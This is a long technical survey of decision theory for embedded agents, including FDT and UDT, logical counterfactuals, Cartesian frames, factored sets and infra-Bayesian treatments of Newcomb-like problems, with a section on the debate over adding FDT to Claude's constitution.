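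*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), a post by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, argues that relying on correlation causes problems too. Suppose the agent asks what it would expect if it learned that its algorithm one-boxes. If a predictor bases its prediction on a gene that correlates with two-boxing, learning that the algorithm one-boxes would be evidence against having the gene, so the agent would one-box. FDT would then be an updateless form of EDT. Counting only correlations with other algorithms doesn't solve the problem. In the smoking case, one can add a program that checks for the lesion and damages the health of anyone who has it. The agent's choice then correlates with what an algorithm does, so the agent gives up smoking for no good reason.

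FDT's defenders often reply that causal decision theory (CDT) has the same problem, since it also takes its graph as given. Demski goes further and suggests that some logical dependence may be easier to learn than causal structure. A robot that repeatedly plays against an exact simulation of itself will quickly infer that it controls the copy, but will have more trouble discovering that the two run on separate computers and are causally independent.

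The comparison is limited, as Yudkowsky and Soares concede, because no one has an account of how to learn logical dependence like Pearl's account of how to learn causal structure.

### What can an agent compute?

According to Demski, MIRI meant "FDT" as an umbrella term for a family of theories, and left it vague partly on purpose. He prefers to defend UDT in a setting where it can be stated exactly, the single-player extensive-form game, which is a tree of chance events and decisions that specifies which decision points the player can't tell apart. UDT picks the policy with the highest expected value, calculated from the root of the tree. It drops the usual requirement that each choice also be best from the point where the player makes it.

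When a problem is given as a decision tree, the expected value of each policy can be calculated without logical counterfactuals. In counterfactual mugging with a coin, for example, paying has an expected value of $4,950. Newcomb's problem also fits if the predictor runs a simulation, because the simulated choice and the real one are two decision points that look the same to the agent. But whoever draws the tree has already decided which events count as the agent's choices, and the same is true of the graphs over computations in functional decision theory.

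FDT can therefore give the right answer to Newcomb's problem once the problem is set up, but critics can reasonably ask for the rule that sets it up. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), by a published decision theorist, accepts that FDT is underdefined and argues that well-defined variants can do what FDT was meant to do.

### Is the advice good?

Schwarz and MacAskill would reject FDT even if someone completed it. Schwarz imagines a person who can avoid ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. FDT recommends refusing, because the blackmailer would probably not have approached someone who refuses. Schwarz calls this advice "insane" because the person can no longer avoid being blackmailed. He admits, however, that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

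Yudkowsky and Soares give a version with larger sums. The blackmailer asks for $1,000, and refusing costs the victim $1,000,000. If the blackmailer mistakenly targets refusers 0.09% of the time, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average. A policy of paying always leads to blackmail and costs $1,000, so an FDT agent refuses. If the error rate is above 0.1%, the agent pays.

MacAskill's best-known case is Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times simulated the agent, and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. She is long dead, and the agent will never meet anyone else.

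FDT recommends Left because if the agent's function returned Left, the simulation would have returned it too, and there would be no bomb. MacAskill thinks this violates the basic principle that an agent who is certain what each option will bring should choose the one with the better outcome.

Demski replies that the odds in the problem favor Left. Before the prediction, an agent disposed to take Left has a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning and otherwise pays nothing, while one disposed to take Right almost certainly loses $100. Left is therefore the better policy for anyone who values their life at less than $10²⁶. Demski compares the agent facing the bomb to a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds, lost, and now calls the bet irrational. He thinks a decision problem should include an account of how agents get into it, and that a theory should be judged by how its followers do over the whole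 process.

Another commenter pointed out that Bomb doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If the simulation saw an empty Left box, UDT can recommend taking Left when it is empty and Right when it holds a bomb, and the agent survives. If the simulation saw a bomb, the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation or the real person. Someone who cares only about themselves would then take Right, which avoids burning if they are real and loses them nothing if they are simulated. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world and doesn't mark any one person as "me".

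In another of Schwarz's cases, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable existence to none. So FDT recommends that he have children, and generations of FDT followers are miserable. This recommendation depends on the missing definition, which would have to settle whether a father and son with different lives and preferences compute the same function.

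Yudkowsky and Soares argue that FDT agents get more utility in "fair" problems, where only the agent's behavior in the problem at hand affects the outcome. They hadn't found a fair problem in which FDT loses, but they couldn't formally define fairness. MacAskill objects that each theory wins by its own measure. An agent already facing the bomb does better with CDT, while an agent who may face many predictors over a lifetime may do better with FDT. Demski replies that followers of CDT and EDT would often choose to follow FDT in later problems if they could, while followers of FDT would keep it.

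Part of this dispute is about what "rational" applies to. MacAskill suggests using CDT to judge dispositions as well as acts, so that defecting can be the right act while being a cooperative person is the right disposition. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) recasts FDT and UDT as "commitment theory", the study of what it would have been good to bind oneself to in advance. This keeps their verdicts, including the one in Bomb, without calling them rational. The post treats counterfactuals as a separate issue. An agent facing someone similar but not identical to itself still needs the right counterfactuals to know what to commit to, so even full agreement on the verdicts would not settle how to define those counterfactuals.

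### Updatelessness about mathematics

An agent that judges policies from an earlier standpoint has to know which standpoint to use. *Another attempt to explain UDT* describes ordinary counterfactual mugging as a case where the agent's choice affects two universes of equal weight, one where the coin lands heads and one where it lands tails.

Now suppose Omega uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is odd, Omega asks for $100. If it is even, Omega pays $10,000 to an agent that would have paid had the digit been odd. An agent that hasn't computed the digit assigns each case a 50% probability, so a policy of paying is again worth $4,950. Then the agent computes the digit and finds that it is odd, and Omega asks for the $100.

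In this version there is no second universe. An ideal Bayesian prior gives probability 1 to every mathematical truth, so from that standpoint the digit was always odd and paying was always worth −$100. To justify paying, the agent must be logically updateless, which means choosing as if it didn't yet know this piece of mathematics. It also needs another kind of logical counterfactual, because it must reason about what Omega would do if the digit were even, although it can prove that the digit is odd. The commitment-theory post argues that MacAskill's proposal fails here for an agent who had not planned for this situation, because once the agent knows the digit, it no longer considers the even case when evaluating either acts or dispositions.

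Deciding from an earlier state of knowledge isn't enough by itself. The agent already knows the digit if it doesn't go back far enough, but if it goes back too far, it doesn't know enough mathematics to work out how Omega decides or what a policy is worth.

The second obstacle in Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows how a learning agent fails. The agent again chooses between 5 and 10, but it also knows a random bit that a much more powerful predictor doesn't know. When the bit is 1, the agent also gets a large reward, say 100, if the predictor expects that it would have taken the 5 had the bit been 0. The best policy is to take the 5 when the bit is 0 and the 10 when it is 1, which averages (5 + 110)/2 = 57.5, while an agent that always takes the 10 averages 10.

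A logical inductor agent learns to always take the 10. When the bit is 0, no reward is available and the 10 is worth more than the 5. When the bit is 1, the agent can no longer affect what it would have done if the bit were 0. Garrabrant rules out other explanations by letting the predictor foresee the agent's exploration and giving it perfectly accurate counterfactuals about what the agent would do with a false bit. Before learning the bit, the agent would want to commit to taking the 5 when the bit is 0, so it would prefer a different decision theory.

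The problem is less contrived than it looks. A person without a secret may refuse to answer certain questions, even though this does them some social harm, so that refusing reveals nothing when they do have one. Poker players use a similar strategy.

A Bayesian agent could go back to its prior over the bit and choose a policy from there. Its current beliefs are that prior conditioned on what it has seen, so the prior already assigns a probability to every case. A logical inductor has no such starting point, because its early prices are cruder guesses that later trading replaces. Soto and Demski spent part of 2023 building UDT agents from logical inductors, but had trouble defining counterfactuals, among other difficulties. In June 2026, a commenter on the Bentham's Bulldog post said that their notes still lacked a precise construction of a "Bayesian logical inductor", which would supply the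 missing prior. Soto had also looked for an impossible world that stays stable however much computation one applies to it, according to a discussion of *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*.

### Racing to commit

Deciding from an early standpoint also gives an agent bargaining power. In a game of chicken, if an agent resolves to drive straight before thinking about its opponent, and the opponent works this out, the opponent can only swerve or crash. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit first, meaning after less reasoning but not necessarily earlier in time. This situation is called a commitment race, and if both agents commit to driving straight, they crash.

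In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Soto argues that an agent that updates less gains bargaining power but unavoidably becomes less able to respond to what others do. Many theories fall between updating on everything and updating on nothing, and there is no agreed measure for choosing among them. Soto expects very updateless agents to do worse on average in complex environments, because they keep acting on bad priors and coordinate poorly.

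One reader suggested that an agent that learns its opponent has committed to driving straight should also drive straight, often enough to make the opponent regret the commitment. Soto agreed that such measures can help in practice, given how real agents tend to think, but did not agree that they remove the trade-off. In another compromise, a small, slow-learning part of the agent sets policies for the rest. The agent then pays Omega for a long time, until the small part changes that policy.

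### Dai's list of open problems

Wei Dai, who formulated UDT in 2009, no longer considers it a settled advance. Dai (2023), in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, lists the problems that were still open when Dai mostly stopped working on decision theory:

1. People seem to care about themselves in particular, and not equally about their copies. Such values are not stable under reflection, and UDT leaves them out.
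2. Commitment races also arise over the order in which agents reason, and it is unclear how to make the most obvious version of logical updatelessness work.
3. UDT turns questions about which observer one is likely to be into questions of preference. This may be wrong, and it is unclear where the preferences would come from.
4. A few CDT agents in a population of UDT agents can do better than the majority.
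5. Game theory is more confusing for UDT agents than for CDT agents.
6. UDT assumes that an agent can read its own source code, which people can't.
7. It is unclear how to define logical conditionals or counterfactuals, and whether the definitions would lead to reasonable decisions.

The fourth problem undercuts the argument that other agents would want to adopt UDT. In a prisoner's dilemma, suppose that two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. Suppose also that 90% of the players follow UDT, 10% follow CDT, and nobody can tell which is which. The UDT players do best by cooperating, and average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The CDT players defect and average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, so they have no reason to switch. One reader thought this no more troubling than the fact that agents benefit from being mistaken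 for cooperators. Dai replied that nobody is deceived, since everyone knows the proportions.

Dai suggested that MIRI might have interested more philosophers by presenting UDT as a source of new puzzles, but then decided that this criticism was unfair because he had not raised it about MIRI's drafts. At the time, UDT seemed to have solved several problems at once, and nobody knew how long the remaining problems would stay open.

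Kosoy objected to Dai calling most of the problems "wide open". She thought they reduced to one difficulty in infra-Bayesian physicalism and one unfinished theory of how agents bargain. When Dai pressed her on the fourth problem, she withdrew some of her claims about bargaining. She granted that the problems were open and that none of the old formalizations of UDT was right, but she thought later progress supported the intuition behind UDT and many of its verdicts. Dai was reluctant to rely heavily on an approach at such an early stage.

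### The debate over Claude's constitution

The same disagreement came up in January 2026, after Anthropic published a constitution describing the values and character it wants its AI model Claude to have. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised the document but thought its most important omission was an explicit discussion of FDT. He wrote that FDT has open problems but is correct, that its rivals are wrong, and that the arguments against it are poor. He also reported that Claude's answers agree with him, though this is weak evidence because a language model learns from what people have written on the subject.

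A commenter replied that MIRI's researchers favor a wider family, logical decision theories, of which FDT is one version with known flaws. The commenter added that telling Claude to follow exactly FDT would probably be dangerous, and that it would be better to explain what a good theory should achieve and why. The commenter had Claude collect published statements by eight researchers, and nearly all treated the subject as unsolved. Participants also distinguished a probably accurate but underspecified description of the right theory from a theory that is ready to implement. Someone mentioned a newer framework, in which agents predict their own actions, as a way to avoid logical counterfactuals.

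Mowshowitz and his critics disagree more about how to use FDT's verdicts than about the verdicts themselves. A constitution could tell a model to refuse blackmail or to cooperate with its copies, since people can recognize those cases. If it told the model to follow FDT in general, the model would have to decide, in each new case, what else would change if its own output were different.

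## Do Cartesian frames supply the missing counterfactuals?

The methods described so far start with an agent that is part of the world and are meant to determine what would follow from an action it won't take. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) instead starts by assuming that an agent can freely choose among several options, and that each choice, combined with the state of everything else, leads to one possible world. A Cartesian frame is a table of these results.

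A frame over a set W of possible worlds has three parts: a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that assigns a world in W to each pair of options, one from A and one from E. It can be drawn as a table with the agent's options as rows, the environment's options as columns, and the resulting worlds as entries. The name alludes to Descartes because the agent in a frame is separate from its environment, as a Cartesian soul is separate from the physical world. Garrabrant treats this separation as one of many ways to describe the world.

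### An umbrella in rain or sun

Garrabrant's first example is an agent that decides whether to carry an umbrella without knowing the weather.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Carry an umbrella | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Carry none | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

A property of the world, such as "the agent has an umbrella", is a set of worlds. Four definitions describe what the agent can do about a property S:

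- The agent can ensure S if every world in some row has the property.
- It can prevent S if no world in some row has it.
- It controls S if it can both ensure and prevent it.
- It observes S if, for any two rows a and b, it also has a row that amounts to "if S, do a, and otherwise do b".

In this table the agent controls whether it has an umbrella, but it can't ensure or prevent rain. It can't observe rain either, because no row represents the option "carry an umbrella only if it rains".

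Now suppose the agent sees the weather before it decides. The table gets two more rows, "carry an umbrella only if it rains" and "carry an umbrella only if it's sunny". The agent now observes the weather. It also controls something new, whether its umbrella matches the weather, as Garrabrant (2020) works out in full in *Cartesian Frames*, the slides for a talk. The table supports two readings equally well. Carrying an umbrella can be the basic action and matching a policy built from it, or matching can be the basic action and carrying the policy.

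Observing something, in this sense, means having options that depend on it, and has nothing to do with sensors. It follows that an agent can't both control and observe the same property, as long as the table has at least one column. An agent that did both for a property S would have an option that amounts to "if S, do what prevents S, and otherwise do what ensures S". Any world that resulted would have to both have S and lack it.

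### Many frames for one world

Two frames are equivalent if deleting duplicate rows and columns from each leaves the same table, apart from labels. Suppose the umbrella table had separate rows for carrying the umbrella in the left hand and in the right. The worlds in W don't record which hand it is in, so the two rows are identical and we can delete one.

What counts as a duplicate depends on how much detail the worlds contain. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, which introduces the theory to philosophers, give the example of someone who may ask for chocolate. There may or may not be any, and the only other snack is an orange or an apple, so the table has four columns. If the worlds record only how much the person enjoys the snack, 3 for chocolate and 2 for either fruit, the kind of fruit no longer matters and two columns are enough:

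| | Only fruit available | Chocolate available |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for chocolate | 2 | 3 |
| Don't ask | 2 | 2 |

Describing worlds in more detail can also change what an agent observes, as Garrabrant explains in *Functors and Coarse Worlds* (2020). Suppose the worlds in the larger umbrella table also recorded which of the four rules the agent followed. A world where the agent carries an umbrella in the rain because it always carries one would then differ from a world where it carries one because it is raining. No row could match one row in rain and a different row in sun, so by the definition the agent would no longer observe the weather, although it behaves as before. This matters for Newcomb-like problems because a predictor may respond to the reasoning behind an act, which a coarse description can leave out.

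Frames can also describe agents inside other agents. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild distinguish two basic kinds of subagent. An additive subagent faces the same environment with fewer options. In their example, a driver values a highway at 5, a country road at 6, and a seaside road at 1, 5 or 7 depending on the weather. If the driver commits to avoiding the country road, we delete its row from the table of values, and the driver with the two remaining roads is an additive subagent of the original driver.

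A multiplicative subagent is like one member of a team. Suppose Alice and Bob can each press a button, and the worlds record only whether somebody pressed it. Together they control this. To describe Alice alone, we move Bob's choice into the environment, so that it becomes a column heading:

| | Bob presses | Bob doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Alice presses | pressed | pressed |
| Alice doesn't | pressed | not pressed |

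Alice can ensure that the button gets pressed, but she can't prevent it. Garrabrant defines an operation called externalizing, which moves part of the agent into the environment, and a reverse operation called internalizing, which moves part of the environment into the agent.

Cartesian frames let us treat the boundary between agent and world as a choice of description rather than a fact about the world. The team's table and Alice's table describe the same button, and the theory defines exactly how the two tables are related. Older models of an agent that exchanges actions and observations with its environment fix one boundary from the start and have no good way to represent overlapping agents.

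### Writing the old problems as frames

A frame gives a world for every option, including those the agent doesn't take, so in a sense it contains all the counterfactuals an agent could want. The difficulty is deciding which frame to use.

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent can take $5 or $10, and there are two candidates for what the universe would do in response. Garrabrant suggests that one can think of the columns as the agent's uncertainty about the counterfactuals, so both candidates fit into one table:

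| | Correct counterfactuals | Spurious counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Take the $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Take the $10 | $10 | $0 |

Either column alone is a valid frame, because the definition allows any function from pairs to worlds. An agent that takes the $5 receives $5 in both columns, so it can't learn from experience which column is right. The left column is obviously correct to a person looking at the problem.

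Demski and Garrabrant pointed out that an outside description of the problem already contains a slot for the agent. A Cartesian frame makes that slot explicit, but whoever writes the frame has to know where it is.

Admitting only worlds that are consistent with the source code of both programs would not avoid the choice, because the code allows only one world and every cell of the table would contain it. Deleting the duplicates leaves a single cell. An agent with one row controls nothing, and it observes everything because all its conditional policies are equivalent. This fairly describes an agent that has proved what it will do and can no longer see an alternative. For a frame to contain a real choice, W must include worlds that the agent's code rules out.

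In Newcomb's problem, the arrangement of the table decides the answer. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild use this problem to introduce frames, with the contents of the opaque box as the columns:

| | Box full | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each column, which is the argument for two-boxing. But the same four worlds also fit into a table whose columns are whether the prediction is right:

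| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

If the prediction is right with 99% probability whatever the agent does, one-boxing is worth far more than two-boxing, as it is under evidential decision theory. The two tables differ only in the order of the entries in the bottom row. The agent's choice can't affect the contents of the box when the columns are those contents, but changing the choice always changes the contents when the columns are the accuracy of the prediction.

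If the predictor is perfect, two of the four worlds are impossible. They make up one column of the table organized by accuracy, so we can delete that column. In the table organized by contents, they are in opposite corners. A frame needs a world in every cell, so to remove either one we would have to delete its whole row or column, which also contains a possible world.

The theory's own operations produce both answers. Suppose the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent, and treat the agent and the copy as a team that can choose any of the four pairs of outputs, each corresponding to a different world. If we externalize the copy's output, we get the table with the contents of the box as columns, and two-boxing looks better. If the team instead commits to matching outputs, two rows remain, worth $1,000,000 and $1,000, and one-boxing looks better.

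The theory gives no reason to prefer one operation over the other. The reason to require matching outputs is that the agent and its copy compute the same function, and this kind of logical dependence must also be supplied to functional decision theory (FDT) from outside. Demski and Garrabrant had made the same point informally when they wrote that an agent with a copy may think it controls both robots or only itself, depending on where it draws the boundary around "yourself". Frames turn this into an exact statement about two tables, which makes the disagreement between causal and functional decision theory easier to see but doesn't settle it.

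### What Garrabrant claimed

Garrabrant didn't present frames as a theory of logical counterfactuals, and said that the theory covers what an agent could do, not what it does or should do. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* lists two faults of traditional models that the framework should remove or make easier to address. These models treat the agent and its environment as basic, with a simple and stable relation between inputs and outputs, and they assume one particular way of dividing the world into variables. Garrabrant hoped that frames would replace the traditional model in researchers' everyday thinking.

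Garrabrant also called connecting frames with logical uncertainty a major open problem. Frames assume a set of possible worlds, most of which are not real, and an agent that is uncertain about mathematics can't be sure which worlds are possible. Rohin Shah, who summarized the work for the Alignment Newsletter, observed that the theory takes choice as fundamental and so can't be applied directly to deterministic physical laws. It describes how agency looks from the inside, once we decide to model something as able to choose.

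The 2021 paper also leaves adding ordinary probabilities to the columns for future work, and without them the theory can't express the claim that an agent maximizes expected utility. The 99% in the Newcomb calculation above is therefore an addition to the framework. This gap is easier to fix than the other, since probabilities could be added to the columns of either table, but they wouldn't show which table to use.

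If the boundary is only a choice of description, counterfactuals may be too, and there may be nothing left to find. Demski and Garrabrant had considered this idea in *Embedded Agency* and didn't think it removed the puzzle, because intelligent agents somehow arrive at the correct column and a theory should explain how.

The framework's most suggestive result for logical counterfactuals is that an agent can't observe what it controls. Suppose someone shows the agent a proof of what it is about to do. If the agent really has a choice, the content of the proof can't be an ordinary observation, because the agent could do the opposite and the proof would be wrong. Garrabrant wanted to say that the agent's decision about how to respond to such a proof comes "earlier" than the proof in some logical sense, even if the agent reads the proof before it acts. That would require a notion of time that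 doesn't depend on clocks.

### Time and factored sets

Frames have no built-in notion of time, but we can recover some of it. In one of Garrabrant's examples, Yosef and Zoe write a three-digit binary number. Yosef picks the first digit, Zoe the second and Yosef the third. Zoe's digit is not observable in Yosef's frame, because Yosef can't make the first digit depend on it. If we externalize the first digit, treating it as part of the environment, the remaining agent picks only the third digit and can base that choice on Zoe's. As time passes, an agent controls less of the world but can respond to more of it.

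In his next framework, presented in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021), Garrabrant drops the agent and tries to find the order of events from the structure of the possible worlds alone. A factored set is a set of worlds together with a list of variables, called factors, such that every combination of their values picks out exactly one world. The history of any other variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. One variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's history. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories share no factors.

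Suppose it rains on 20% of days, and the agent's umbrella matches the weather on 90% of rainy days and 90% of dry days. The agent then has an umbrella in the rain on 18% of all days, gets wet on 2%, carries a useless umbrella on 8%, and goes without one in dry weather on 72%. Rain and umbrellas are correlated, but an ordinary causal graph couldn't show which influences which from these two variables alone. Adding "the umbrella matches the weather" as a third variable reveals the direction of influence.

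1. Matching is independent of the weather, so their histories have no factor in common.
2. If we know whether the agent has an umbrella and whether it matches the weather, we know the weather. Every factor in the history of the weather must therefore be in the history of the umbrella or of the matching.
3. None of them is in the history of the matching, so they are all in the history of the umbrella. The weather comes before the umbrella.

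A causal graph could support the same conclusion if someone thought to include the matching variable. Factored sets don't depend on anyone thinking of it, because they cover every way of dividing the worlds into variables.

The inference assumes that the independence in step 1 isn't a numerical coincidence. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) proves that two variables are structurally independent if and only if they are statistically independent under every probability distribution in which the factors are independent of one another. The paper, which Eisenstat co-wrote, appeared about half a year after MIRI closed the team. It offers factored spaces as an alternative to causal graphs, one that can represent both probabilistic and deterministic relationships at all levels of abstraction. Representing computations would require deterministic relationships, since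 a program's output follows from its code with certainty.

The three steps can be applied to Newcomb's problem. Suppose 80% of players take one box, and the predictor is right about 99% of those who take one box and 99% of those who take both. Whether the predictor is right is then independent of the choice, and together with the contents of the box it determines the choice. By the same argument, the choice comes before the contents, even though the predictor filled the box the day before. This order favors one-boxing. If the predictor were instead right about 99% of full boxes and 99% of empty ones, the contents would come first.

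A defender of causal decision theory can reasonably reply that the data can't distinguish an act from the disposition that led to it, and that the disposition existed before the predictor filled the box. If some players let a last-minute coin toss settle their choice, the predictor would be right about only half of them, and the independence would disappear. Garrabrant's exploring agent had the same problem, because it couldn't use what it learned from random acts to judge acts that a predictor could foresee. Factored sets give a clear meaning to the claim that a choice can come before a prediction of it, but the claim's truth depends on which choices the data include.

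### Do factored sets address logical counterfactuals?

They don't directly. The Newcomb calculation works because different players choose differently, but a single deterministic program whose output has been worked out has the same output in every world consistent with its code. No factor is needed to determine that output, so its history is empty and it is independent of everything, including a prediction made by an exact copy of the program. To imagine another output, we would again have to put impossible worlds into the set and decide how to factor them.

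Still, finding an order among computations would be useful. Eisenstat's counterexample to proof length showed that a sensible counterfactual shouldn't reason from an action back to its causes, and nobody could say which mathematical facts come first. The AXRP podcast episode *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021) introduces the subject with a similar puzzle about chess. My move depends on my guess about your next move, which depends on my move. This looks circular if a guess and the move it concerns are the same thing. In a footnote to the first post on Cartesian frames, Garrabrant had suggested that a rough description of a computation might come earlier in logical time than its exact details. A rough idea of your reply could then come before my move, and the reply itself after it.

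Inferring such an order from data requires probabilities for mathematical statements, which a logical inductor provides. While the inductor is uncertain about a program's output, one can treat the output as a variable and test what is independent of it. Once the output is proved, the variable has only one value, and the evidence about its place in the order is gone. The agent would have to keep using an order it had inferred before the proof, which again raises the open problem of how to be logically updateless.

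## How does infra-Bayesianism handle Newcomb-like problems?

Cartesian frames leave the choice of table to whoever describes the problem. In Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism, the agent has to settle on a description by playing the same game many times. Kosoy told AXRP in 2021 that the theory solves a very large class of the problems that people invented updateless decision theory (UDT) to solve, and that nobody had fully formalized UDT before. An infra-Bayesian agent can reach UDT's answers without working out what would follow from an impossible action. It plans for the worst case, and it ignores any case in which a perfect predictor guessed wrong because it counts that case as too good to be the worst.

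### Why the true hypothesis is out of reach

A reinforcement learning agent takes actions, receives observations and rewards, and tries to learn which way of acting earns the most reward. A Bayesian one starts with a list of hypotheses and a probability for each. Each hypothesis gives a complete probability distribution over what the agent will observe for any actions it might take. If one of the hypotheses is true, the agent's predictions come to match what happens, but this isn't guaranteed if none of them is.

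A longer list of hypotheses doesn't solve the problem. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, points out that an agent can't treat every environment as possible. Kosoy gives a reason that applies to Newcomb's problem in particular. The agent has to compute with all of its hypotheses, so each must take less computation than the agent itself. A predictor that simulates the agent takes at least as much computation as the agent, so no hypothesis on the list can fully describe a world that contains the predictor.

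As one reader objected, an agent can store a compressed description of a world that includes itself, using the same quining technique that gives the five-and-ten agent its own source code. But a hypothesis also has to yield predictions in time for the agent to use them, and having its own code doesn't give the agent a quick way to find out what it will output.

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* shows how badly an agent can do in a world that none of its hypotheses describe. Suppose that every hypothesis treats successive observations as independent, like coin tosses. The agent has a good action and a bad one. It takes the bad action as long as the observations strictly alternate between 0 and 1, and after the first exception it takes the good action forever. If the observations were fair coin tosses, the agent would take the bad action an average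 of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 times over its whole life, so this rule is nearly perfect by the standard of its own hypotheses. But if the observations always alternate, the agent takes the bad action every time.

### Credal sets and the maximin rule

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe only part of the world. Suppose the world is an endless sequence of bits, and the hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit is 0. The hypothesis does not constrain the odd-numbered bits, which might follow a pattern that no computer could work out. Formally, the hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions in which every even-numbered bit is 0 with probability 1.

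This is a credal set, a closed convex set of distributions. "Convex" means that any weighted average of two members is also a member. For a single yes-or-no event, a credal set is a range of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.45. A Bayesian could average over all the members, but that would produce a single distribution, which assigns definite probabilities to the odd-numbered bits too.

A credal set gives each policy a range of expected values, so the agent needs a rule for comparing ranges. Under the maximin rule, it picks the policy whose lowest expected value is highest. It chooses as if an adversary would then select the worst distribution in the set for that policy.

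*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the rule with two slot machines. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism sets both probabilities anew each round. The worst cases are 0.3 and 0.4, so the agent plays the second machine. It keeps playing the second even if the first has paid more often so far, because the mechanism might lower the first machine's probability once the agent switches. A Bayesian who considered all the allowed probabilities equally likely would also choose the second machine, but some other priors would favor the first.

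An agent that considered every possible world would find all policies equally hopeless, so its hypotheses have to rule something out. The agent has a list of them, with a prior weight wᵢ for each credal set Hᵢ, and it rates a policy π by

V(π) = Σᵢ wᵢ × min { expected reward of π under P : P in Hᵢ }

It is therefore an ordinary Bayesian about which hypothesis is right, and a pessimist about whatever that hypothesis leaves open.

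### Keeping the value of ruled-out branches

Kosoy and Appel found that an agent abandons its own plans if it learns from observations in the obvious way, by updating every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule and applying maximin again. The best plan often hedges so that the agent doesn't do too badly in any branch. Once the agent forgets the branches that didn't happen, it has no reason to hedge. In counterfactual mugging, for example, the agent would like to be someone who pays, but it refuses when Omega asks for the $100.

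Their solution is to attach two numbers to each distribution μ. The scale λ records how much probability the agent originally gave to the branch it is now in. The constant b records the expected reward from the branches that didn't happen. The value of a reward function f is then

λ × E_μ[f] + b

When the agent observes an event L, it keeps only the part of μ in which L happens. It multiplies the expected reward from the rest of μ by λ and adds the result to b. Finally, it rescales the whole set, which doesn't change how the policies rank.

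If the set has only one member, b is the same for every remaining option, so it makes no difference and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. With several members, differences in b can change which member is the worst case. Unlike a Bayesian update, this update also depends on the agent's utility function and on what the agent would have done in the other branches.

### Predictors that are never wrong

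Hypotheses in reinforcement learning describe which observations follow which actions. "Omega will correctly predict what I do" doesn't have this form. Kosoy's agent instead uses a hypothesis in which Omega can predict anything, but the agent receives the highest possible reward (infinite in the original version) if its action proves the prediction wrong. Omega is never wrong, so this never happens, and the hypothesis fits everything the agent sees.

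In Newcomb's problem, the agent then faces this table:

| | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | highest reward |
| Take both | highest reward | $1,000 |

The worst case is $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, so the agent takes one box. It never has to consider a world in which Omega is wrong, because such a world is assigned the highest reward and so is never the worst case for either choice.

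In counterfactual mugging, the constant b represents the expected payoff from the branch that did not occur. Suppose the coin has landed tails and Omega is asking for $100. If Omega predicted that the agent would pay, b is the value of the heads branch, 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000. If Omega predicted a refusal, b is 0. The tails branch has a scale of 0.5, so paying costs 0.5 × $100 = $50.

| | Omega predicted payment | Omega predicted refusal |
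|---|---|---|
| Pay | $4,950 | highest reward |
| Refuse | highest reward | $0 |

The agent pays. The worst-case value it assigns to paying is $4,950, which is also the policy's expected value before the toss, so the agent has no reason to change its plan afterwards.

Kosoy introduced the infinite reward as an ad hoc device, but she and Appel later found a more natural interpretation. If a hypothesis forbids an event, the set of distributions that could follow the event is empty, and the minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, part of a 2025 series by Gelb, develops a version in which probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability of a logical contradiction. The agent in this version minimizes its worst-case loss, and a contradiction adds no loss.

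This is close to the reverse of the five-and-ten problem, where a false antecedent could make the $10 look worthless. Here, a contradiction counts as the best possible outcome, so an agent that plans for the worst case ignores it.

Gelb also works through XOR blackmail, where this agent acts differently from one that follows evidential decision theory (EDT). A house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost its owner $1,000,000. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites and can predict the owner sends a letter asking for $1,000. He sends it only if there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner won't. Under EDT the owner pays, because paying is evidence that the house is sound. But an owner who would pay gets the letter whenever the house is sound, and loses 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average, while one who would refuse loses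 $10,000. Wrong predictions can't make either figure worse, so the infra-Bayesian owner refuses.

### Does the encoding explain anything?

One critic complained that the agent only does what its designer built into it, and asked why a designer who wants to ignore cases in which Omega is wrong wouldn't cross them out, instead of adding them with infinite value and then ignoring them. Another reader thought the Newcomb calculation was just EDT with zero probability on wrong predictions. That is correct for Newcomb's problem, but an EDT agent wouldn't pay in counterfactual mugging.

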